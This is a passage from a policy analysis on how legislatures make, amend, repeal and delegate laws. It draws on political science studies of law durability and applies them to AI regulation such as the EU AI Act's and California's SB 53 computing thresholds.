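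Delay has also prevented some mistakes. If the moratorium had survived in July 2025, California and New York could not have enforced the safety laws they enacted that September and December. Congress would have overridden state laws without setting national rules to replace them. According to CSIS, OpenAI publicly called for the government to license powerful models in 2023. A Congress able to act quickly might have created a licensing system before anyone knew how to test for the dangers it was meant to control, and established companies would have found it easier than new ones to get a license. Nobody can say whether that law would have turned out badly, so this benefit of delay is much harder to prove than its costs.

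State experiments have influenced Congress. The June draft used the same revenue threshold as California's SB 53 and much the same definition of catastrophe. CSIS concludes that the states have served as test beds, because the strictest bills failed and the moderate ones became law. The later bills don't include SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's first AI act, will enter Congress in January, where he can explain what went wrong with the act.

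But that record only shows which rules legislators and companies will accept, not which ones prevent harm. For the largest AI models, comparing states may never show that. Researchers can compare people in states with and without a privacy law, but the same few AI developers have to follow the California, New York and Illinois laws at once, and they release the same models everywhere.

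## Statistical studies of how long laws last

To find out how often laws made in a certain way go wrong, political scientists have followed hundreds or thousands of laws and recorded when legislatures changed or repealed them. Case histories can't measure this because each shows only how one law went wrong. Two findings from the American studies conflict.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that significant US laws last longer without amendment when they were written by strong, unified coalitions than when they were written by diverse ones. Maltzman restated this result in a later project report on the grants website Grantome, writing that Congress amends a law sooner if it passed under divided government.

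Ragusa's *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010) examined repeals of landmark laws between 1951 and 2006. It found instead that laws passed under unified government are at greater risk of repeal in the long run, according to Brenner and Fazekas's *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (2021).

The conflict matters because Madison's supporters and the defenders of strong majorities both expected negotiated laws to last. If Maltzman and Shipan are right, both sides have been wrong, at least about amendments.

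### How researchers measure a law's risk of repeal

Researchers usually use event-history analysis, also called survival analysis, to study how long laws last. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how long patients survive an illness. *Using Event History Analysis in Historical Research* (McCammon, 1998) lists the kinds of event the method suits, such as a revolution, a strike or the passage of a law.

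The central quantity is the hazard, which is the chance that an event happens in the next period to something that has escaped it so far. For a law, the repeal hazard is the chance that the legislature repeals it in the next period, given that it is still in force. Suppose a researcher follows 100 laws:

| Years after passage | Laws followed at the start | Repealed | Hazard | Estimated share still in force at the end |
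|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 6–10 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 72% |
| 11–15 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 68% |

After ten years, 72 laws remain, but 12 of them passed too recently for anyone to know what happens next, so the researcher leaves those 12 out of the last row. Multiplying the chances of surviving each period gives the final share, 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684.

Researchers compare two groups of laws using a hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.68 means that laws in one group face 68 percent of the risk faced by laws of the same age in the other group. This ratio would lower the three hazards in the table to 6.8, 13.6 and 3.4 percent, and about 78 percent of the laws would survive instead of 68 percent. In this example, a 32 percent lower hazard therefore saves only about nine laws in every hundred.

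A single ratio can mislead if the two groups' risks of repeal cross over time. Suppose laws passed under unified government have a 5 percent chance of repeal in their first five years and, if they survive, a 20 percent chance in the next five. For laws passed under divided government, the chances are 15 percent and then 5 percent. After five years, 95 percent of the laws from unified governments survive, compared with 85 percent of those from divided governments. After ten years, the shares are 76 and 81 percent. A researcher who stopped at five years would therefore conclude that laws from unified governments last longer, while one who continued to ten years would conclude the opposite.

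### Amending a law is different from repealing it

The simplest way to reconcile the two American findings is to treat amendment and repeal as different events. A bargain between parties may leave gaps that later Congresses soon have to fill by amendment, but neither party campaigns to repeal a law it helped to write. A law written by one party may need fewer amendments, but its opponents may still try to repeal it when they win power. The bipartisan Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the largely Democratic Dodd-Frank Act followed this pattern.

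In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa explains why repeal is unusually difficult. Sponsors of an amendment can adjust it or trade votes until enough members support it, but a repeal restores the earlier law, so members can only accept or reject it. Groups that benefit from a law organize to keep it. The party that passed it also tends to defend it as part of its reputation, even when the law is defective. Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types, and repeals were the least likely to become law.

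Some evidence suggests that bargaining leaves gaps in laws. *Stepping on Congress* (Maltzman, Mark and colleagues, 2014) found that courts are more likely to interpret a major law if it passed under divided government or if the House and Senate disagreed when it passed. Vague compromises would produce this pattern, but a single party can also write vague laws, as Democrats did with the right to financial data in section 1033 of Dodd-Frank.

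In practice, amendment and repeal are not always clearly distinct. After failing to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, in 2017, Republicans reduced its penalty for not having insurance to zero. This change ended a central part of the law but counts as an amendment. Other amendments make a law stronger, as the EU's ban on nudification systems did.

Brenner and Fazekas reconcile the findings differently, suggesting that the effect of unified government changes as a law ages. In their account, a unified government can write a more coherent law and give officials more room to adapt it. This protects the law for its first few years, but the advantage later becomes a disadvantage. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same laws for decades and record amendments and repeals separately.

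### When Congress repeals major laws

Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, identified 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 in each two-year Congress. Repeals were more likely when the majority party was united and when it had just won control after a long time in the minority. Such a party has accumulated laws it wants to repeal, and its members are willing to let their leaders act.

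Unity within the majority party has a greater effect on repeal when the party has long been out of power. In 1995, Republicans took control of both chambers after decades in which they had rarely held either. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, a typical increase in their unity (one standard deviation) would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a 208 percent increase). For a majority that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade, greater unity had no effect. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended.

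Over the next few years, that Republican Congress repealed the Glass-Steagall Act's separation of commercial and investment banking, the national speed limit, and the main federal program of cash aid to poor families. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was president throughout, so these repeals happened under divided government. Ragusa writes that unified control at the time of the vote is only a weak predictor of repeal. The 2010 finding instead concerned who controlled government when the original law passed.

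Ragusa also found little sign that Congress repeals laws because they are defective. If that is right, repeals mostly reflect party competition and are weak evidence of which laws worked. Congress is most likely to repeal a law in its first ten years, before people and companies have adjusted to it. Every major AI law is still well under ten years old.

### Majorities, speed and amendments in Europe

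Brenner and Fazekas collected more than 2,500 national laws passed in France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2012, and recorded each month in which a parliament modified one. In their fullest analyses, which covered 2,185 laws, about a quarter of the laws changed at least once before the end of 2012. The risk of a change was highest in the first 20 to 30 months. The EU amended its AI Act at about the same age, which was not unusual timing for an amendment, although most laws in the sample had not changed by the end of the study period.

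| Feature of the law | Hazard ratio for a first modification | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Largest governing party held one more percentage point of seats | 1.02 to 1.06 | 2 to 6 percent higher risk |
| A coalition governed | 0.77 to 0.83 | 17 to 23 percent lower risk, but weak evidence |
| Parliament spent twice as long on the bill | About 1.07 | 6 to 7 percent higher risk, but weak evidence |
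| Text was 1,000 words longer | 1.008 | 0.8 percent higher risk |

In three of the four versions of the analysis, laws passed by a governing party with ten more percentage points of seats had a 49 to 76 percent higher risk of being modified. In the fourth version, the increase was about 16 percent and could have been due to chance. Italy and the United Kingdom account for most of the pattern.

This result makes the conflict between the American findings harder to dismiss. Brenner and Fazekas measured amendments, as Maltzman and Shipan did, yet found that stronger majorities passed less durable laws. The difference between parliamentary and congressional systems could explain this. A British government with a secure majority can amend its own act a year later without other parties' votes, while an American party usually loses full control before it can do so. The extra amendments might therefore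 correct careless laws or update good ones, and the data do not distinguish between the two.

Laws that spent longer in parliament needed as many changes as laws that passed faster, or slightly more, although they should have needed fewer if longer debate removed mistakes. This counts against the idea that a few more months reliably produce a stable law. It does not prove that debate is useless, because contested bills take longer and also attract more attempts to change them.

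Hungary requires a two-thirds majority to pass some laws. Among laws from 1990 to 2014 that parliament amended before the next election, those requiring two-thirds had fewer amended passages, and longer laws had more. Neither the time parliament took to pass a law nor the share of members voting yes made a measurable difference. The two-thirds rule makes amendments harder to pass whether or not a law is good, so having fewer amended passages is weak evidence of quality. The comparison also leaves out laws that parliament did not amend during the term, which probably include many of the best drafted.

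Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, and over the next four years Hungary's parliament amended 252 of the laws it had passed in the same term. Those laws averaged almost 35 amended passages each, compared with about 25 for the whole period since 1990. In December 2010 an opposition member complained that a third of new legislation corrected mistakes made three weeks earlier. The speaker of parliament later conceded that some of the laws had needed amending but said none had done any damage. The term does not stand out statistically after allowing for the length of the laws and other differences, so the figures alone do not show that the party's dominance led to hasty lawmaking.

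### Whether impact assessments make laws more stable

An impact assessment is a government's forecast, made before a law passes, of what the law will cost and achieve. Brenner and Fazekas mainly wanted to know whether laws with one last longer. They found a 32 to 42 percent lower risk of a first modification. When they counted repeated modifications, the risk was between 28 and 49 percent lower. (The paper gives 38 percent as the lower end of that second range, but its own ratio of 0.72 implies 28.)

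Almost all of the difference appeared after power changed hands. As long as the government kept the same political leaning, laws with assessments changed about as often as laws without them. Once a government of a different leaning took over, the risk of change rose by 30 percent for laws without an assessment, and laws with an assessment changed about half as often as laws without one.

Brenner and Fazekas interpret this as a restraint on the next government, which finds it harder to justify rewriting a law that appears technical and well researched. Their explanation fits the pattern better than the idea that assessments catch mistakes. If assessments mainly caught mistakes, the government that passed the law should also have needed to correct it less often.

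The comparison has a serious weakness, because governments choose which laws to assess. They can skip an assessment for emergency measures, which are likely to change soon anyway. The four countries also differ widely. About 48 percent of British observations involved a law with a published assessment, compared with 2.5 percent in Hungary. The comparison also counts a thorough British study the same as a one-page formality. Brenner and Fazekas describe their results as associations rather than proof of cause.

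### Political instability and badly drafted laws in Italy

How often a legislature changes a law is only an indirect sign of how well it wrote the law. In *From Weber to Kafka* (2021), Gratton, Guiso and colleagues examined the text of 75,865 Italian laws from 1948 to 2016, about 100 million words. They compared laws from before and after the end of the Cold War, which upset Italy's party system. Until then, the Christian Democrats had led every government for decades. Afterward, parties split and coalitions changed often, and the expected career of a member of parliament fell from 11.5 to 6.5 years.

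Manuals on legal drafting supplied four measures of quality:

| Measure | Why it matters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length | Long sentences are harder to understand | 198 characters | 241 characters |
| Gerunds per 1,000 words | In Italian, they often obscure who must do what | 0.46 | 1.91 |
| Laws with a preamble | It usually lists other laws the reader needs to know | 37% | 68% |
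| References to other laws per 1,000 words | The text makes less sense by itself | 6.2 | 11.7 |

The amount of legislation also grew, from 261,000 to 475,000 words every three months. Gratton and colleagues found no similar break in German legislation, so the end of the Cold War alone probably did not cause the decline in Italy. Changes in the subjects of Italian laws do not explain it either.

They offer a model of why instability would have this effect. Voters want competent reformers but cannot tell a good reform from a useless one until officials carry it out. A politician with nothing useful to offer can still pass a law and look competent if the term ends before anyone sees the results. The risk of exposure is higher when the bureaucracy works quickly and the term is long.

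In one example from the model, half of politicians are competent, and half of those have a good reform to propose. Incompetent politicians then pass nothing if officials carry out more than two-thirds of reforms before the term ends. They pass a useless reform 17 percent of the time if officials carry out half, and 39 percent of the time if officials carry out only a fifth. Useless laws add to the officials' backlog and slow them further. This makes the next useless law safer to propose, so a short period of instability can do lasting damage.

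The behavior of individual members fits this account. Gratton and colleagues used members' earnings outside politics as a rough measure of competence. In parliaments that ended early, the less competent members introduced 18 percent more bills and passed 30 percent more laws than in parliaments that ran their full term. High earnings are a doubtful sign of skill at making laws, but the difference between parliaments in the same country is harder to dismiss.

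The Italian evidence gives some support to both sides of the argument about majorities. Gratton and colleagues suggest more checks and more gridlock as one remedy, since a legislature that passes fewer laws gives its officials time to catch up. But they also treat a small parliamentary majority as a reason to expect an early election, so a government with a larger majority should have less need to impress voters quickly. Their measures concern clarity rather than calibration, so the exemption for everyday software in Colorado's first AI act would pass all of them even though it had no effect.

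### How many laws divided governments pass

Studies of how long laws last cover only laws that passed, so it matters whether divided government changes which laws pass. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew listed the landmark laws that Congress enacted between 1947 and 1990. He found that unified governments did not pass noticeably more of them than divided ones, contrary to what most political scientists had believed.

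Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000) showed in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* that Mayhew had combined two lists of laws that divided government affects in opposite ways. Divided government produces about 30 percent fewer laws that observers considered landmarks when they passed, but more laws that were recognized as landmarks only in retrospect. These effects largely cancel out when the lists are combined.

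Howell and colleagues sorted all 17,663 public laws of the period by importance. Divided government made no real difference to the number of laws that were important but not landmarks, and it increased the number of trivial ones. The researchers prefer judgments of importance made at the time for measuring what Congress produces. For judging quality, though, the laws whose importance became clear only later are more interesting, since a law's reputation at passage depends partly on publicity. The number of such laws rose under divided government, which is a small point in its favor, although an important law can still be a bad one.

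The effect on landmark laws may also be modest in absolute terms. Benjamin Schneer's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns?*, published by the Niskanen Center, describes research on a much longer span of American history. It found that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by only a few per congressional term, with large differences between periods.

Some divided governments act more often than unified ones. Bernecker's *Divided We Reform?* compared welfare reforms in US states between 1978 and 2010 and found that a state was around 25 percent more likely to adopt one under divided government. The result held in an analysis of close elections, where chance plays a large part in who governs. A later version, also called *Divided we reform?*, uses case studies to suggest that governors and the two legislative chambers competed for credit. Australia's main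 parties competed in much the same way over the minimum age for social media. Such competition requires a reform that voters in both camps want. Welfare reform met that condition, but a duty of care for AI developers may not.

Curry and Lee found in *The Limits of Party* (2020) that most laws Congress enacts, including major ones, still attract substantial support from both parties, even when one party controls the government. This complicates all of these comparisons, because a sample of laws from unified governments contains many bipartisan bargains as well as mostly one-party laws like Dodd-Frank. Researchers who classify laws by who held office instead of who voted for them will therefore underestimate any difference between one-party and negotiated laws.

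### Only the bills that pass enter the sample

The most serious problem with comparing how long laws last is selection. The bills that pass under divided government probably differ from the ones it blocks.

In a hypothetical set of ten proposals, five are popular with both parties and five with only one. A later legislature would repeal 10 percent of laws like the bipartisan five and 50 percent of laws like the others. A unified government passes all ten, so the average risk of repeal for its laws is 30 percent. A divided government passes only the bipartisan five, so the average risk for its laws is 10 percent. The divided government's laws appear a third as likely to be repealed, even though bargaining did not change the text of any of them.

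Selection could therefore produce Ragusa's 2010 result by itself. It explains Maltzman and Shipan's finding less well, because the easy bills that survive divided government should need less amendment, not more, so their result is harder to dismiss. But selection could also increase the need for amendment if divided governments pass major laws mainly during crises, when members of both parties are afraid to vote no. A law like Sarbanes-Oxley may then need early repair because Congress wrote it in a panic.

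Lawmakers also adapt what they propose. *Governing Through Gridlock* (Craig 2023) studies how divided government changes the issues that state legislators work on, since they need something to show voters whichever party is in charge. Counting failed bills would not fully solve the selection problem, because it would miss the bills that lawmakers never wrote.

One way to reduce the problem is to compare policies that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. *How long do policy changes matter?* does this for state referendums since 1900 that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A policy that won 50.1 percent of the vote should resemble one that won 49.9 percent in almost every other way. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies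 had passed at a later attempt, mostly within the first few decades.

The difference of about 40 percentage points is good evidence that passing a policy has very long-lasting effects, whatever its merits. It gives some support to the fear that early rules on a new technology will become permanent. But all of these policies went through the same process, so the study cannot show whether a strong majority or a bargain makes better law. Comparing unified and divided governments that resulted from close elections would come nearer to an answer, but the election results would still affect which bills passed as well as how legislators wrote them.

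### What these studies can contribute on technology law

The samples cover many kinds of laws, and only a small share concern technology, so the results may not apply to technology laws. A tax or pension law can work for decades without much change, while a rule about a particular kind of software may need revision every few years. If so, a technology law that nobody has amended could be outdated because of policy drift and still score as a success on this measure.

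State AI laws could eventually provide a better sample, if researchers follow them after passage, which the Brookings study did not do.

Researchers would need hundreds of laws to test whether those negotiated between parties are amended less often than one-party laws. If the negotiated laws had a 32 percent lower risk of amendment, and the study included equal numbers of each kind, researchers would need roughly 210 amended laws for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A 32 percent reduction is about the smallest that Brenner and Fazekas linked to impact assessments when they looked at first changes. If a quarter of the laws changed during the study, as in the European sample, researchers would have to follow about 840 laws. A study of that size could be possible within several years if states keep passing AI laws at their 2026 pace, although many of those laws are too minor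 to provoke an amendment.

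## Who may update a law after it passes

Studies of how long laws last count amendments and repeals, so they miss changes that a regulator or minister makes without a new vote. Australia's communications minister, for example, used such a power to bring YouTube under the country's age limit. These powers can keep a technology law useful when the legislature is deadlocked. But legislators have to grant them first, and party control affects how willing they are.

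### Why legislatures delegate less to a rival executive

A legislature can write the details of a law itself or delegate them to officials. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) compares this choice to a company's decision to make a part or buy it. Writing the details takes time and expertise that legislators lack. If they delegate, an agency may use its power in ways they dislike, and Congress can overrule the agency only if the House, the Senate and usually the president agree. This implies that Congress will delegate less when the president belongs to the other party.

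Epstein and O'Halloran tested this on 257 major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They first calculated the share of a law's main provisions that gave discretion to the executive. They then reduced that share according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as spending limits, public hearings or an expiry date:

discretion = share of provisions that delegate × (1 − kinds of constraint ÷ 14)

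If 12 of a law's 40 provisions delegate power and the law has seven kinds of constraint, its score is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. The average score was 0.18. Divided government lowered scores by about 0.04, roughly a fifth of the average, after allowing for the complexity of the subject and the views of the committee that wrote the bill.

Complexity had the opposite effect, leading Congress to give officials more discretion. Several tax and minimum-wage laws gave them none, but the 1958 law that created NASA scored 0.51 for discretion. AI is probably closer in complexity to space than to the minimum wage, so even a divided Congress would have a reason to delegate.

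The index is flawed because it counts a power to set safety standards for an entire industry the same as a power to design a form. Bolton and Thrower (2015) say research on discretion has progressed slowly because discretion is hard to measure.

Huber and Shipan (2002), in *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, studied every law affecting people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income Americans, that US states enacted over two years. Their basic measure of detail was length, since a longer law usually gives officials more instructions. *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* (Farhang, 2021) reports that they found divided governments wrote more detailed laws. Huber and Shipan also separated instructions about policy from those about procedure, because an official can file every required report and still choose the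 policy.

Later research on the states supports only part of this. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (Vannoni, Ash and Morelli, 2020) analyzed state laws from the twentieth century onward, using software that identifies the subject and verb of each sentence. Unified governments delegated more power to governors, as expected, but divided government made no clear difference to the number of legal provisions, the paper's measure of detail. *Delegating Power to Bureaucracies* (Volden, 2002) examined state welfare laws from 1935 to 1996 and found that legislatures delegated under both unified and divided government. The procedures they imposed varied, as did who could appoint the officials.

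Party control therefore has more effect on how much discretion legislators grant, and on what terms, than on whether they grant any. *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* found some delegation in more than 99 percent of major federal laws from 1947 to 2016. The laws on finance and data protection loosely fit the expected pattern of broader delegation under unified control. A unified government wrote the broad delegations in Dodd-Frank, and India's governing majority left much of its data protection act to ministers. But a divided Congress also left the auditing standard under Sarbanes-Oxley to a new board.

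### How divided government spreads enforcement

Legislators who distrust a president can also divide the power to carry out a law. Farhang and Yaver (2016), in *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, measured this fragmentation in major regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008. Their index combines three counts: the officials and bodies that a law empowers, the federal agencies among them, and the times it gives several bodies the same job. They found that fragmentation was strongly associated with divided government. Legislators also fragmented power more when they were less certain of keeping their majority.

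An AI law could, for example, let one agency write safety tests, a second impose fines, and state attorneys general enforce the same duties. A president who wanted to weaken the law would then have to influence all of them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had no such protection, because one new director could halt most of its work. But dividing power this way would also make useful updates harder, since all the enforcers would have to change their approach. Farhang thinks the net effect on policy is probably impossible to measure.

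Congress can bypass agencies by letting people sue to enforce a law. Farhang's earlier article *Legislating for Litigation* (2018) reports that private parties brought over 95 percent of the federal civil cases based on statutes in 2017. It links this reliance on lawsuits partly to divided government combined with polarized parties. Judges then do much of the updating, as when they applied the 1988 video rental law to websites.

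Agencies can keep making policy under old laws while Congress is deadlocked (Metzger, 2015). Boushey and McGrath (2016) argue that conflict between a state's governor and legislature gives officials more opportunity to make policy themselves. A divided legislature may therefore write a strict new law and still be unable to stop an agency from stretching an old one. Metzger finds that a polarized Congress still controls agencies, but mostly through delay, inaction and budget limits, which make it harder for them to function.

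### Rules written by a regulator

In delegated rulemaking, a law states a general duty and a regulator fills in the details. A US agency normally publishes a proposal, considers public comments and issues a final rule. The White House reviews important rules from most agencies before publication, and companies can challenge the rules in court.

Congress can also cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. This takes only a simple majority in both chambers and the president's signature, because the filibuster does not apply. Republicans used the act in May 2025 to cancel a rule that would have let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervise the largest digital payment apps. Once a rule is cancelled, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar one unless Congress passes a new law authorizing it. Although a rule is easier to make than a statute, another party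 can cancel it more easily when it wins full control.

*A Race for the Regs* argues that unified governments set short deadlines for rules so that agencies finish them before an election changes who is in charge. Section 1033 of Dodd-Frank set no deadline for its rule, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finished it less than three months before a change of president.

In the EU, the Commission can change specified parts of a law through a "delegated act", which Parliament or the Council may reject but not rewrite. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act added several of these powers. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission must act by August 2, 2027, to limit AI duties for products whose own safety laws already provide equal or better protection, but it may not reduce the overall level of protection. The purpose, according to the Council of the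 EU's text, is to avoid duplicate requirements. How far the duties are limited will depend largely on what the Commission accepts as equal protection, and manufacturers have an incentive to argue for a loose standard.

### What Loper Bright changed

In June 2024 the US Supreme Court made it harder for federal agencies to update a law by reinterpreting it. Since *Chevron* (1984), judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* overruled *Chevron* and required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a term, and courts then check that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set.

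Rules on internet providers show the effect. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified broadband as a lightly regulated "information service" in 2002, as a more strictly regulated telecommunications service in 2015, and as an information service again in 2017. Courts upheld all three decisions under *Chevron*. The FCC restored the stricter classification in 2024, but in January 2025 a federal appeals court applied *Loper Bright*, held that broadband is an information service, and struck down the new rules. A future commission would probably need a new law or a contrary Supreme Court ruling to restore them.

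The decision gave companies a more stable rule after two decades of reversals, but it left them with a 1996 definition that only Congress, which is gridlocked, can rewrite. Open banking faces a similar problem, because the judge who blocked the 2024 rule owed no deference to the bureau's view of who counts as a customer's "representative".

Courts have allowed Congress to delegate broad power when it does so clearly. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, in June 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold the commission's wide power to set the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. If Congress wrote an AI law with rules for "dangerous models" without defining the phrase, judges would have the final say on what it means. An agency would have much more discretion if Congress expressly authorized it to define the phrase by rule. *Loper Bright* does not bind state courts interpreting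 state laws, so it has no direct effect on California's AI rules.

### Technical standards

Legislators can also leave engineering details to standards bodies. In the EU, the Commission requests a standard, committees of experts draft it, and national standards bodies vote on it. Products that meet the standard are presumed to comply with the law only if the Commission then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal.

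Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that some product laws let a manufacturer rely on a standard instead of hiring an outside assessor. Under the amended AI Act, adding a high-risk AI system to such a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to hire one.

Standards can be revised without reopening the law, but much can depend on when experts finish writing them, as the AI Act's missing standards show. The Commission may write its own substitute, called common specifications, if the standards bodies fail. Companies supply many of the experts, because few campaign groups can afford to attend technical meetings for years. That gives industry influence over questions that are only partly technical, such as how much error is acceptable in hiring software.

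Public access has also been a problem because standards bodies sell their documents. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for two campaign groups that wanted free copies of toy safety standards, on the grounds that such standards form part of EU law.

### Sunset clauses and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless its supporters win a vote to renew it. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues that temporary laws suit newly recognized risks, because legislators can act early and vote again once they know more. Expiry dates are common in American law, and half of the laws in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample put a time limit on some delegated power.

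An expiration date can force Congress to revise a law, as it did with the surveillance powers in section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. The National Security Agency used them to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans, as Edward Snowden's documents revealed in 2013. The section was due to expire on June 1, 2015, so members who wanted to keep it had to reach a deal. The next day, a Republican Congress and a Democratic president enacted a law that ended the bulk collection and renewed the other powers. In March 2020 the powers expired again, and this time the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on a renewal.

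A useful law can also expire by accident. A 2015 law with support in both parties protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a budget dispute, and Congress revived it about six weeks later for only a few months. Any veto player can block the renewal of a temporary law, so a sunset clause is most dangerous under gridlock. A government with a secure majority can instead renew a bad law with little debate. Romano, who proposes sunset clauses in crisis laws, and Coffee, who objects to them, both assume that renewal would be seriously contested.

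A review clause requires an evaluation but leaves the law in force, so nobody has to find votes to keep it or act on the findings. The GDPR requires the Commission to report every four years. In its first report, in June 2020, the Commission acknowledged problems with cross-border cases, but it took three more years to propose its regulation on enforcement procedure. In its second report, in 2024, it did not call for rewriting the law, yet it proposed the Digital Omnibus the following year, largely for economic reasons.

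Britain acted faster after reviewing the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs surveillance of communications. The act required the home secretary to report on it after about five and a half years. The report appeared in February 2023, an independent review followed, and Parliament amended the act in April 2024. The government had a majority and wanted the main changes, which gave the intelligence agencies more freedom to use some large datasets. In both cases, whether the government wanted to change the law seems to have mattered more than the obligation to review it.

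A review puts more pressure on legislators to act when it is combined with an expiry date. In Texas, most state agencies cease to exist after 12 years unless the legislature renews them, and a commission studies each agency before the deadline. By the commission's own count, legislators have adopted about 80 percent of its recommendations since 2001. Some of those changes would surely have happened anyway, and the commission includes legislators who know what their colleagues will accept.

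The date of a review also affects how much evidence it can draw on. The AI Act as passed in 2024 called for a full evaluation by August 2029. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the amended act will not take full effect until 2028, so the evaluators will have at most about a year of evidence on some of its duties.

### A computing threshold that stays the same

The training thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10²⁵ calculations) and California's SB 53 (10²⁶) become less accurate as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation.

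Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. An earlier study led by Ho, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), put the rate at nearly threefold. Suppose that a dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train at the start of 2026. The computation needed to reproduce it would then fall as follows:

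| Start of year | If efficiency improves threefold a year | If efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The computation needed for the ability falls below a threshold after log(C ÷ F) ÷ log(g) years, where C is the computation originally needed, F is the threshold and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. For the EU's threshold, this takes about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. Models with the ability would fall below California's threshold almost immediately. The calculation assumes that the computation needed for every ability falls at the average rate, which is unlikely, but even the slower rate is fast compared with the pace of most legislation.

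Signs of this problem have already appeared. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used under 10²⁶ operations in training. If California counts operations the same way, SB 53's duty to publish a report on each new frontier model does not apply to these models.

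A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips improve and budgets grow, ordinary models pass a threshold that only the most advanced once reached. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

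These two problems call for opposite corrections. Raising the number would spare developers of ordinary models, while lowering it would catch small models with dangerous abilities. A regulator therefore also needs a way to deal with individual models, and here the two laws differ considerably:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who starts a change** | The Commission, by delegated act | The state's Department of Technology recommends changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027 |
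| **Who must agree** | No further vote, but Parliament or the Council can reject the act, normally within three months | Both chambers and the governor, through an ordinary bill |
| **Models below the threshold** | The Commission can designate them one by one | No power to add them individually |

A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*.

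The EU's system looks more flexible, even though the EU has many more veto players. A small minority cannot block a new threshold, because opponents need a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. But nobody can force the Commission to propose one. The 27 governments and Parliament amended the AI Act in about eight months without settling the threshold, partly because they had already assigned that job to the Commission.

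California's Democrats delegated less than theory predicts for a unified government. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency change its computing threshold by regulation. SB 53 leaves such changes to legislators, who can act quickly if the governor agrees. The department's first recommendations are due within weeks. How legislators respond will be an early test of whether one-party control keeps a technical rule up to date.

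### Accountability, capture and predictability

The main democratic objection to flexible powers is that legislators can take credit for a popular goal and leave the unpopular choices to unelected officials. Epstein and O'Halloran quote the law professor David Schoenbrod, who argues that delegation breaks the link between a legislator's vote and the law. They answer that Congress rarely delegates without constraints and writes detailed laws itself on contentious subjects such as taxes and the minimum wage. Their low average score supports this, but an agency's most important power may come from a single provision, which an average can hide.

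Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The danger is serious in AI because regulators depend on a few companies for information and often recruit from the same small group of experts. Writing the details into the statute does not remove this danger. Epstein and O'Halloran cite the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, in which Congress set exact rates using numbers largely supplied by industries. A lobby that gets a favorable number into a statute may also keep it longer, since changing it takes another vote.

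One objection to flexible rules is that they may change after companies have invested. Bertuzzi presents the EU threshold as a conflict between adapting the law and keeping it predictable. The objection is strongest when a regulator can reverse a whole policy after each election, as the FCC did with broadband. It is weaker for a threshold, because developers already have to cope with technology that changes faster than the threshold does.

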